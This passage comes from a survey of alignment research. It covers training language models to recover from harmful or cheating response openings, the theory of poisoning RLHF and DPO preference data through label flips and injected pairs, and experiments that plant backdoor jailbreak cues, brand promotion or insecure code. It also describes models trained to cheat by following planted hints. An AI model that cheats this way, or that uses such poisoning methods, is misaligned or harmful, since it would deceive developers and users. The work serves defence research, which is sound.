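| Recovery from bad beginnings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training on bad beginnings helped in both situations but transferred only partly to harmful text that came later. Training on all positions closed most of that gap. On Gemma 2 9B, however, it protected less well against bad beginnings. The model continued them harmfully 14 to 29 per cent of the time, compared with 7 to 23 per cent after training on bad beginnings.

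Bach and colleagues instead train the model to give lower scores, in harmful contexts, to tokens that the base model favours. The rate of harmful continuations after a bad beginning fell from 90.1 to 14.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Results on five general benchmarks changed by no more than 1.2 points in any of the four models they tested.

Reinforcement learning can widen the set of starting states too. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, trained models that write out their reasoning before answering. They began some training responses with another model's flawed reasoning, which favoured complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The policy earned a high reward only if it overrode this reasoning. Average safety scores were 12.3 per cent higher on openly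 harmful requests and 21.0 per cent higher on disguised ones than after the same training from ordinary starts. Helpfulness on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones was 7.8 per cent higher, and mathematical ability did not decline. The share of responses with flawed openings and the length of those openings had to be tuned, because they control a trade-off between safety and avoiding needless refusals.

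In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether covering the states is enough. They taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, then tried to remove the behavior. Their method, PEARL, begins some training responses partway through saved examples of cheating and rewards the policy for what it writes next. The table gives the share of questions on which a model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the planted wrong answer with it.

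| Training | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (cheating model) | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Fine-tuning on recovery from cheating | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| GRPO from ordinary starts | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning on recovery did no better than fine-tuning on good answers, so covering the bad states was not enough by itself. PEARL, which trained the policy on its own recoveries from those states, did better. GRPO probably failed on the smaller model because it lacked good answers to reinforce, since it compares four answers to each question and learns nothing if all four earn the same reward. PEARL lost its advantage when He and colleagues retrained the smaller model on large amounts of the original cheating data. The cheating then returned more after PEARL than after ordinary fine-tuning.

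Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover in states drawn from a chosen distribution of bad beginnings. If the reference policy starts to recover with probability p₀, his solution raises this to σ( log( p₀/(1−p₀) ) + μ ), where μ is the weight of the penalty, with no discount for later positions. With μ = 5, a 1 per cent chance becomes 60 per cent, but a one-in-a-million chance becomes only 0.015 per cent. The formula assumes that each state counts as much towards the KL penalty as towards the recovery penalty. In the objective as he writes it, a state counts towards the KL penalty only as often as the policy reaches it, so changing behaviour in a rarely visited state adds almost nothing to the KL penalty. The harm comes from shared parameters, because the change also affects ordinary responses, as in the lower win rate that Qi and colleagues measured.

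Another remedy protects the opening of a response from later training. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent, although the data were harmless. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens more heavily than changes to later ones, the rate was 3.2 per cent and summary quality barely changed. On a mathematics dataset, the same constraint lowered accuracy from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent. The constraint preserves existing refusals but doesn't teach the model to recover once a response has started badly.

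### Objective, data or gradient descent

In the recovery experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred examples changed behaviour deep into a response once the data included states where the model was wrong. This suggests that gradient descent can train late tokens. It is still limited, though, because a finite training run is unlikely to pick up a difference as small as the 0.001 in the example.

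The states in the data are the best-supported cause. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write the examples determine these states, while in RLHF the policy largely does. As the policy improves, it stops making the mistakes it could learn to recover from. The same effect can also protect a model from learning harmful behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that, in training environments that reward harmful behaviour, safety training could keep models from producing that behaviour, which left nothing for the reward to reinforce. Base models of the same size, without safety training, learned to exploit the reward.

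The objective would be the deeper cause if reward models ignored whether a response recovers. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the differences that mark a preferred response are often concentrated in its early tokens, so a reward model trained on such data might score a response mainly by its opening. Developers could test this by giving a reward model pairs of responses with the same bad beginning, one that recovers and one that continues in the same way. If the scores are equal, visiting more bad states won't help until the reward changes. If the response that recovers scores higher, the objective already favours recovery and the policy needs more practice in those states.

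## Corrupted preference labels as an optimisation problem

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons of the same two responses to one prompt, and 800 of them favour response A over response B. Someone who wants the reward model to score the two equally can reverse 300 labels, which leaves 500 on each side. Without reversing any labels, they would need to add 600 comparisons in favour of B, because the 800 labels for A stay in the data. If the developer has only 10 comparisons, split 8 to 2, 3 reversals or 6 additions are enough.

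The number of labels an attacker must change grows with the number of labels on the targeted prompt, so a prompt with few labels takes few changes, however large the rest of the dataset is. This assumes that the reward model learns each prompt separately. Real reward models share parameters between prompts, so honest labels on similar prompts make the attack harder. The attacker also needs access to the right labels. If 40 contractors share the work at random, each labels one comparison in 40 on average, so a lone contractor would have to be lucky or able to choose which prompts to work on.

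If the labels are tied between responses A and B, the policy only returns to the reference policy's preference between them. An attacker who wants B most of the time has to push the labels further towards B, by an amount that depends on β. Suppose the reference policy writes only A and B, equally often, and the attacker wants B 90 per cent of the time. By the closed form for the best KL-penalised policy, B's reward must exceed A's by β log 9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labels must then favour B by 9^β to 1.

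| Target | β | Labels reversed | Comparisons added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally often | any | 300 | 600 |
| B 90% of the time | 0.1 | 355 | 797 |
| B 90% of the time | 1 | 700 | 7,000 |

When β is small, optimisation turns a narrow majority of labels into a strong preference, so the attacker needs only a narrow majority. As the required majority grows, the number of added labels needed rises much faster than the number of reversed labels needed. If B needs a share p of the labels, an added label for B also enlarges the total, so it makes only 1 − p times as much progress as a reversal. One reversal is therefore equivalent to two additions when B needs half the labels, and to ten when it needs 90 per cent.

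### The threat model

Three groups have turned this kind of counting into a general theory, and each specifies the attacker slightly differently.

- Goal. The attacker has a target policy, π†, and succeeds if the trained policy is within a distance ε of it.

- Knowledge. The attacker knows the honest data, the reference policy, the training method and the features that the model uses.

- Permitted changes. In Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, the attacker can only inject new preference pairs. In Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, and in Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the attacker can only flip existing labels, as a dishonest labeller could.

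- Budget. The attacker can make at most K changes.

Write C for a set of changes and π_C for the policy that the developer's method produces from the changed data. The attacker's problem is to

minimise |C| subject to ‖π_C − π†‖₁ ≤ ε.

Nika and colleagues measure the distance as Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y |π_C(y|x) − π†(y|x)|, where ρ(x) is the probability of prompt x. This distance ranges from 0 to 2. An attack within a budget of K exists if the smallest |C| is at most K.

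This distance works for attacks meant to change the model's behaviour in general, but it can miss a narrow attack. Suppose the target policy differs from the honest policy only on a single prompt that makes up one in 100,000 prompts. The two policies are then at most 0.00002 apart, so with ε = 0.01 the honest policy already counts as a successful attack. Describing an attack on a rare prompt requires either a tiny ε or a distance measured on that prompt alone.

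### How many pairs an attacker must inject

Nika and colleagues use the same weighted-sum reward as in the earlier brand-mention example, r(x, y) = w · f(x, y), with feature vectors of length at most 1. For DPO they assume a log-linear policy, with π_θ(y|x) proportional to exp(θ · f(x, y)). The developer adds a small penalty to the training loss, which guarantees a single best set of parameters. The penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖² for the reward model and (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² for DPO.

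The simplest case has no honest data at all. Let w† be the weights of a reward for which the target policy is optimal. Training ends at w† only if the pull of the injected pairs exactly balances the penalty. Taking the component along w† gives

λ‖w†‖² = Σ_i u_i / (1 + e^{u_i}),

where u_i is the margin by which w† scores the preferred response in pair i above the other. The function u/(1 + e^u) never exceeds c ≈ 0.2785. Pairs with small margins contribute little to the sum, and so do pairs with large margins, because the model already ranks them confidently. The attacker therefore needs at least λ‖w†‖²/c pairs to produce this reward, and Nika and colleagues prove that this number, rounded up, is enough. With λ = 1 and ‖w†‖ = 5, it is 90.

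The table gives their main bounds for one-step problems and omits rounding and, for DPO, small terms for the tolerance. S and A are the numbers of prompts and responses, and n is the number of honest pairs.

| Method | No honest data | n honest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, no KL penalty | at most λ·SA·m² / (c·s²) | at most ((2n + λ)/c) · (SA·m²/s² + ‖w̄‖·√(SA)·m/s) |
| RLHF, KL penalty | at most λ‖w†‖² / c | at most (λ‖w†‖² + 2n‖w†‖) / c |
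| DPO | about λ‖θ† − θ_ref‖² / c | at least λ‖θ† − θ_ref‖² / c − n |

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest score, so the target policy has to be deterministic. It must beat its alternatives by a margin m. The vector w̄ is what the reward model would learn from the honest data. The quantity s is small when the features barely distinguish the target from a policy that differs from it on only one prompt. For text, SA is extremely large, so this bound gives little information about language models.

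With a KL penalty, the size of w† replaces the number of prompts and responses. The reward that makes π† optimal is β log(π†/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt, so w† grows with β and with the distance between the target and reference policies. This agrees with the opening example, where a smaller β made the attack easier.

The example can also be used to check the formula. Let the single feature be 1 for A and −1 for B, and let λ be negligible. For the target of 90 per cent at β = 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 7,890 injected pairs. An attacker would need 7,000 copies of the original comparison, or about 5,500 pairs with a freely chosen feature difference. But for a tie, w† is 0 and the formula gives 0 pairs, although the true number is 600. The formula ignores the limit that bounded features place on the influence of any one pair. The theorem for RLHF without a KL penalty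 excludes such cases by requiring ‖w†‖ to be at least 0.64 in a one-step problem, and the penalised formula needs a similar condition.

In these results, the number of injected pairs grows with the dataset size n only in the upper bounds, which show how many pairs are enough. The upper bound for DPO is among them, growing roughly in proportion to nβ + λ. The one lower bound that allows for honest data falls as n rises. Yang and colleagues cite the results as showing that the number of injected pairs an attacker needs grows linearly with the dataset. The opening example does show linear growth for a single prompt with a fixed split of labels, but no general theorem establishes it for injection.

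### Is DPO harder to poison than RLHF?

Nika and colleagues divide their lower bound on the number of injected pairs for DPO by their upper bound for KL-penalised RLHF. They call this ratio κ, and DPO takes at least κ times as many injected pairs as RLHF. Because κ increases with the distance between θ† and θ_ref, they conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than RLHF does when the target is far away.

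They point out that the bound is informative only if λ‖θ† − θ_ref‖² exceeds cn, and they consider this condition mild because real targets often differ greatly from the reference policy. With λ = 1 and 1,000 honest pairs, the distance ‖θ† − θ_ref‖ must be at least 16.7, which is enough to change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to about 300 trillion. With 160,000 pairs, it must exceed 211. The condition is therefore demanding at the size of real preference datasets unless λ is large.

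The comparison also depends on how each method applies its penalty. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, a reward with weights w leads to the policy with θ − θ_ref = w/β. Substituting this into the DPO loss gives the reward-model loss with λ/β² in place of λ. At β = 0.1, DPO therefore has an effective penalty 100 times as strong. If the developer gave the RLHF reward model a λ 100 times larger, both methods would produce the same policy from the same data, and an attacker would need the same number of pairs for each. The theorem therefore shows that a stronger pull towards the reference policy increases the number of pairs needed to reach a distant target, not that leaving out the reward model makes training safer. The increase also applies to honest data that disagree with the reference policy.

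### What one flipped label does

Nika and colleagues left label flips for future work. Flips have a simpler effect than injections because of a property of the logistic function. Write z for the margin of a preference pair, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The pair contributes −log σ(z) to the loss. After a flip it contributes −log σ(−z), and

−log σ(−z) = −log σ(z) + z.

Flipping a label therefore adds exactly z to the loss, whatever the model. For a log-linear policy, z = β(θ − θ_ref) · Δ, where Δ = f(x, y_w) − f(x, y_l) is the feature difference between the two responses. The gradient of z is then βΔ, which does not depend on θ, so flipping a given label shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. This result for log-linear DPO is the central theorem of Yang and colleagues.

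Now let g† be the gradient of the honest loss at the target parameters θ†. Training on the corrupted data ends at θ† exactly when the gradient there is zero, so the shifts have to cancel g†:

Σ_{i flipped} βΔ_i = −g†.

Since feature vectors have length at most 1, Δ has length at most 2 and each flip contributes at most 2β. The number of flips is therefore at least ‖g†‖/(2β).

The bound is exact in the opening example. At a tie, each of the 800 labels for A contributes −β to the gradient and each of the 200 labels for B contributes +β, for a total of −600β. Dividing 600β by 2β gives 300 flips.

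A small β protects against flips only through the λ penalty. Yang and colleagues observe that a smaller β weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed g† may take more flips. However, apart from the part due to λ, g† also contains a factor of β, so the β cancels. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the bound for the 90 per cent target from 700 to 355. Direct counting gives the same numbers.

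The bound is usually not exact, because it assumes that every flip can push in the required direction. An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the feature differences already in the honest pairs. If, in every pair, either both responses mention a brand or neither does, flipping labels cannot teach a log-linear policy to mention it, but injecting new pairs could. Yang and colleagues note that deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers little protection, because an attacker can settle for an approximate solution.

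Yang, Xu and Lai's later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), is mainly about defences, but its measurements give some idea of how far label flips can go with real data. The attack aimed for a policy that departs from the reference policy as far as the honestly trained one does, but in the opposite direction. It used 6,000 preference pairs from each of three public datasets. Flipping 5 per cent of labels left 67 to 70 per cent of the target gradient uncancelled, while flipping 30 per cent left 10 to 17 per cent. A greedy search chose the flips, so better choices might cancel more.

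### Certificates that no attack fits the budget

The lower bound also works as a certificate. If it exceeds K, no attack with K flips can make θ† the exact result of training. Yang and colleagues derive two more certificates from the directions of the shifts. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the vectors βΔ_i, let B be the length of the longest column, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. No set of at most K flips can reduce the gradient at θ† to length δ or less if

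‖g†‖ − δ > √K · ‖V‖, or

(‖g†‖ − δ)² > B² · ( K + μK(K−1) ),

where ‖V‖ is the largest singular value of V. Shifts in different directions add up less efficiently, so a dataset with varied comparisons is harder to attack. For example, take ‖g†‖ = 10, B = 1 and δ = 0. If all the shifts are at right angles, the second certificate rules out attacks with fewer than 100 flips. At μ = 0.1 it rules out fewer than 28, and at μ = 1 fewer than 10, no better than the simple bound.

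In real data, μ will often be close to 1, because one pair of near-duplicate comparisons is enough. The first certificate is less sensitive to a single duplicate, but it can be weak too. In the opening example, it rules out only attacks with fewer than 90 flips, although the true minimum is 300. A developer can compute all three and use the strongest.

A certificate with δ = 0 rules out only the exact target. At β = 1, 299 flips in the opening example leave the policy choosing A 50.1 per cent of the time, which users could not tell from a tie. The gradient changes by at most Nβ² + λ per unit of distance in parameter space, where N is the number of pairs, so the developer can rule out every result within a distance r of θ† by setting δ = (Nβ² + λ)r. For r = 0.01, which covers policies that choose A up to 50.5 per cent of the time, δ is 10 and the simple bound, now (‖g†‖ − δ)/(2β), falls from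 300 to 295 flips.

Each certificate also covers only one target policy. An attacker who wants the model to recommend a brand doesn't care what it says on other subjects, so many different policies would work, and the attacker needs only as many false labels as the easiest of them requires. Computing g† requires the honest labels, so a developer can use certificates to judge how vulnerable a trusted dataset would be to later tampering, but not to tell whether a dataset of unknown history already contains false labels.

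### More labels than features

Kusaka and colleagues published a theory of how to attack with the fewest label flips several months before Yang and colleagues published what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of label flips in offline RLHF. Kusaka and colleagues study a reward model that multiplies a language model's internal features by a vector of weights. Each comparison gives a difference between the features of two responses, and the label sets the sign of that difference. If the features stay fixed, the labels affect the learned weights only through the sum of these signed differences, so any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model.

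With 4,000 features, this gives 4,000 equations. In a dataset of 160,000 labels, the attacker can therefore choose among many sets of flips that produce a given reward, including some with fewer flips than the obvious ones. In simulations, these smaller sets appeared once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to a fixed set can't reduce the number of flips needed to produce a given target reward, because it adds equations without removing any.

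Their lower bound on the number of flips is ‖p‖₂² / ‖p‖_∞. Here p is the change that the attack would make to the probability of each label, after removing the part that has no effect on the learned reward, and ‖p‖_∞ is its largest entry in absolute value. Producing a tie in the opening example requires changing each of 1,000 probabilities by 0.3, so the bound is 90/0.3 = 300, which is again the exact answer. In the theory, the attacker can adjust label probabilities continuously, and the developer is assumed to minimise the average loss under them. This fits a dataset with many labels per pair better than one with a single label per pair.

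### Knowledge and the power to invent pairs

Real attackers rarely know the training data and the model's features in full. They need at least as many changes as a fully informed attacker, so the lower bounds and certificates still hold. The upper bounds no longer hold, because they rely on changes that only a fully informed attacker could choose. Security arguments should therefore rest on the lower bounds, but those are the weaker results in Nika and colleagues' analysis.

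The upper bounds for injection also assume that, for any vector, the attacker can find two responses whose features differ by that vector. For text, Nika and colleagues interpret this as being able to find, given a prompt and a response, a second response at approximately the required distance and direction in feature space. With thousands of features and a finite set of readable sentences, a suitable response may not exist, and one that does may look odd to a reader. The constructions for RLHF also consist of many identical pairs, which a simple check for duplicates would remove. A realistic attacker would need more varied pairs, and probably more of them.

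All the bounds assume that training finds the exact optimum. Stopping early leaves the policy closer to the reference policy, which usually makes a distant target harder to reach, but the model also learns less from honest labels.

### Which results survive in neural networks

The identity for a single flip survives completely. Reversing a label adds z to the DPO loss of any model, including a large neural network. What changes is the gradient of z, which is

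β ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) )

and now depends on θ. Flips that push towards the target at the start of training may push elsewhere later.

A similar lower bound holds for a single setting of the parameters. If training on the corrupted data stops at θ† with zero gradient, the shifts evaluated at θ† must cancel g†. The number of flips is therefore at least ‖g†‖/(βG), where G is the greatest length of ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) at θ† for any pair in the data. But many parameter settings of a neural network produce nearly the same policy, and the attacker needs only one of them. The smallest bound over all these settings could be much lower, and nobody has a practical way to compute it.

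The converse result is weaker. Yang and colleagues explain that flips that cancel the gradient at θ† make it a stationary point of the corrupted loss, but training may converge to a different one. The argument that a small remaining gradient implies a policy close to the target also fails, because it requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction. In their paper on defences, they tested a small network with one hidden layer of eight units on fixed features. Flipping 30 per cent of labels cancelled about 90 per cent of the gradient at a target trained on fully reversed labels. Gradient cancellation can therefore work beyond log-linear policies, though this network is far smaller than a language model.

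In two-stage RLHF with a linear reward, flipping a preference label shifts the reward model's gradient by the constant vector Δ, so the same counting applies to the learned reward. The effect on the policy then depends on how the separate policy optimisation step responds to the changed reward, and over-optimisation can give a small change in the reward a large effect on the policy.

Kusaka and colleagues' results are less reassuring for trainable features than for fixed ones. In the worst case, the network reorganises its features so that the only one that matters is the target reward. The thousands of equations then reduce to one, and the guaranteed minimum cost can fall sharply. Kusaka and colleagues consider this case too pessimistic, because several reward functions may fit the corrupted labels equally well and ordinary training might not find the attacker's. Nevertheless, the protection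 from having many features is unproven when training can change them.

One way to get stronger guarantees is to treat a very wide network as a linear model with fixed features, because neural tangent kernel theory shows that training approaches that of such a model as the network gets wider. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses this approximation to compute exact certificates against label flips for classifiers, mainly on graph data. A similar certificate for preference training would have to cover the log-probabilities of whole responses and, in two-stage RLHF, the policy optimisation that follows.

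## What poisoning experiments have found

The bounds in the previous section assume that training reaches its exact optimum, and most of them assume a simple model. Experiments with real language models drop these assumptions, and their results look contradictory. In one experiment, about 200 false labels made a reward model unreliable on the attacker's chosen prompts, but changing the policy took ten times as many. In another, 200 false ratings led a model to write insecure code in most of its answers. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model already sometimes writes what the attacker wants.

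### Hostile labellers

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a labeller who wants the model to write longer answers, which cost more because commercial services charge by the token. In their attack, RankPoison, the labeller can see the whole preference dataset and reverses 5 per cent of the labels, choosing those whose reversal rewards length but does little damage to safety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, using a dataset of 330,000 comparisons.

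The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the share of answers that a separate classifier flagged as harmful rose from 7.4 to 9.9 per cent. A cruder version of the attack, which chose at random among labels that favoured the shorter response, produced an average length of 74 tokens and a harmful share of 13.7 per cent.

The change in the reward model was much less striking. It preferred the longer response in 41.5 per cent of test pairs before the attack and 50.2 per cent after it. Its accuracy on safety fell by only one point. The reward model had only stopped favouring short answers, yet after PPO training the answers were 36 per cent longer.

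In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave the labeller the more ambitious goal of planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret cue. The aim is for the model to comply with any harmful request when the cue is present and stay safe otherwise. The attacker writes some of the prompts and labels the responses. The table shows results for LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 42,500 comparisons. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the safer response higher.

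| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Backdoor in the policy after one pass of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Poisoning even 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy with the cue to 42.5 per cent. At that level the reward model barely distinguishes between safe and harmful responses, so it gives PPO little signal to change the policy. This can explain part of the gap between the two stages without any special robustness.

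Accuracy barely differs between 4 and 5 per cent poisoning, so it can't be the whole explanation. Rando and Tramèr point to two other quantities that grow with the poisoned share: the margin by which the reward model prefers harmful responses, and the number of prompts containing the cue in the policy's training data. The second depends on their assumption that the developer reuses the labellers' prompts for PPO.

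They called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and thought that 5 per cent might be impractical for a real attacker. In their own tests, however, 3 per cent was enough for a weaker backdoor after a second pass of PPO. It was also enough when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic, though that backdoor had limited effect on other topics. The responses came from an existing dataset, so the attacker couldn't choose prompts to suit the model under attack. The 5 per cent threshold may therefore not hold for other attacks or pipelines.

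Once the model had learned the backdoor, PPO also extended it to requests and topics that were not in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that generalised this way.

### Poisoned public datasets

Developers often download preference data instead of collecting it. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who adds comparisons to a public dataset to make a model praise or criticise a target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, without any cue. They added 3,500 comparisons to a set of 349,000 from Reddit (an extra 1 per cent) and 2,000 to a set of 44,000 from Anthropic (an extra 4.6 per cent).

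The poisoned reward models scored the attacker's kind of response above the response people originally preferred in 80 to 95 per cent of test pairs, on average across targets. Their accuracy on unpoisoned comparisons did not fall. Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter model with best-of-N sampling. The model generated 32 responses to each prompt, they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones, and they repeated this three times.

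They counted an attack as successful if mentions of the target in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10 per cent of replies. Attacks succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 cases involving praise, the final model mentioned the target favourably in at least 95 per cent of its replies, including replies to unrelated questions, which would be easy to notice.

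The attacker's responses had also gone into the data for supervised fine-tuning, so the model had learned to write them before any reward model scored them. To separate the two effects, Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned model's responses. It selected few that mentioned the target until most of the available responses did. They estimate that an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model would probably need the clean language model to produce the desired kind of response more than about 5 per cent of the time. The estimate is rough because it comes from runs in which both stages were poisoned.

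*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the widest survey of models, trained 22 open models of up to 32 billion parameters with DPO. One attack altered 3 per cent of the comparisons so that a cue would make the model mention a particular company or political subject. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5 9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5 14B. Without the cue, most models behaved almost normally.

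Model size had no consistent effect. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it was 67 points at 7 billion and 12 at 13 billion. A low score doesn't show that a model is safe. For one company name, changing only the cue raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from about 6 to 97 per cent.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rises roughly linearly with it. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, but their fitted formula for the same company and model gives few mentions at low shares. The formula puts mentions at 0.06 per cent of answers with no poisoned data, 0.25 per cent with 1 per cent poisoned, 4.5 per cent with 3 per cent and 79 per cent with 5 per cent. This looks more like a threshold,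 much as Rando and Tramèr found with PPO, although other targets became common at lower shares.

### PPO and DPO under attack

DPO should be easier to poison than PPO because it trains directly on the labelled pairs. PPO can reinforce a harmful response only if the policy generates it during training and the reward model scores it highly, and DPO requires neither.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) examined this risk in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment? Maybe More So Than You Think*. According to *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, they tested DPO against a backdoor attack similar to Rando and Tramèr's and against random label flips with no cue. Thresholds from separate papers may not be comparable, because the papers can differ in model, data and definition of success. A fair test would use each method to train the same model on the same poisoned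 pairs, then count harmful responses the same way.

Results for DPO alone vary more than a simple ranking of the two methods would suggest. The increases in *PoisonBench*, which ranged from under 1 point to 82, all came from DPO. When Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four related methods on Llama 2 7B, the average damage was 30.0 points for DPO and 22.7 for the most resistant method. The average was 28.6 for a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, so protection against random mistakes helped little against deliberate poisoning.

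A model trained with DPO can also learn a preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training with 10 per cent poisoned pairs. The attack succeeded more often on new prompts after this training, but the preference the models learned carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. This is plausible because DPO compares only the two responses in a pair, so a model can rank the attacker's response above the alternative and still almost always write something else.

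*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO with a rule-based reward uses no preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. It also cites Blagoev and colleagues' attack on GRPO in a setting where untrusted computers generate the training responses.

### A compromised training platform

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh built a compromised training platform for a user who wants to reduce hate speech. The platform detects comparisons involving hate speech and reverses their labels. A quarter of the 6,192 comparisons were in the targeted group. The table shows the accuracy of two small reward models on an ordinary test set.

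| Targeted labels reversed | Share of all labels | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 13% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

These drops are modest for so much corruption, but an average over all topics can hide a severe failure on one of them. Suppose a quarter of the test pairs involved hate speech, and the attack reversed the DistilBERT model's judgements on them. Its accuracy on those pairs would fall from 66 to 34 per cent, but its overall accuracy would fall by only 8 points, close to the observed drop of almost 7. A developer would therefore need to measure accuracy separately on sensitive topics, using labels that the platform had not handled.

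Entezami and Naseh then trained GPT-2 policies of 117 to 762 million parameters with PPO. A clean reward model generally gave lower scores to the policies trained on corrupted rewards, and the distribution of scores shifted noticeably even when the platform reversed only a quarter of the targeted labels. The shift was not uniform, and no human judges checked the responses. The experiment shows that the attack can work from inside the software, but it provides little evidence of how strong the attack would be in large models.

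### Ordinary users

Users who rate a chatbot's answers can also supply training data. Such a user has much less power than a labeller in the earlier experiments, because the model writes every response. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what a user can do with only prompts and ratings. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes makes a false or unsafe statement, then rates those answers positively. The developer later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's.

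Most of their experiments used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single responses rated good or bad. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured them.

- Invented animals. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement, the model chose the false one 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 or 65 per cent afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the weaker version mostly removed the model's preference for the truth. In open-ended answers, the model went back to what it had known before.

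- False financial news. Choices of the false statement rose from 34 to 81 per cent, but again the effect did not carry over to open-ended answers at this scale.

- Insecure code. The model chose the insecure option 53 per cent of the time, and wrote the insecure pattern in 60 per cent of open-ended solutions.

The code attack succeeded on the most important measure, what the model wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows. Even when they made half of 10,000 examples malicious, the attack using invented facts produced false statements in only 16 per cent of open-ended answers. An attacker who could write training examples directly achieved 93 per cent with the standard 200. The training method could therefore teach the false fact, but ratings given in an artificial conversation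 transferred poorly to ordinary questions.

With DPO instead of KTO, the figures for invented animals were 11 per cent when the model chose between two options and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11 per cent is far below KTO's 51 or 65 per cent. They tried only the first half of the attack on GPT-5, which produced the false statement in 43 per cent of attempts. No one trained GPT-5 on the resulting ratings, so this shows only that a strong model can produce the false statements the attack needs.

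### Why the findings seem to conflict

The table puts the main experiments side by side and converts shares into numbers where the dataset's size allows it.

| Study | Attacker | Data altered | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labeller who sees all the data | 5%, about 16,500 labels | Policy: answers 36% longer |
| Rando and Tramèr | Labeller who also writes prompts | 0.5%, 212 pairs | Reward model: almost indifferent to harm when the cue is present |
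| Rando and Tramèr | The same | 5%, about 2,100 pairs | Policy: complies with harmful requests when the cue is present |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Contributor to public data | 1% or 4.6%, 3,500 or 2,000 pairs | Policy: praises or criticises the target in 18 of 24 cases |
| Fu and colleagues | Someone who edits the dataset | 3% | Policy: mentions rise by 1 to 82 points |
| *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* | Training platform | 6–25%, about 390–1,550 labels | Reward model: accuracy falls by 1 to 7 points |
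| Hillel and colleagues | User who rates answers | 10%, 200 ratings | Policy: insecure code in 60% of solutions |

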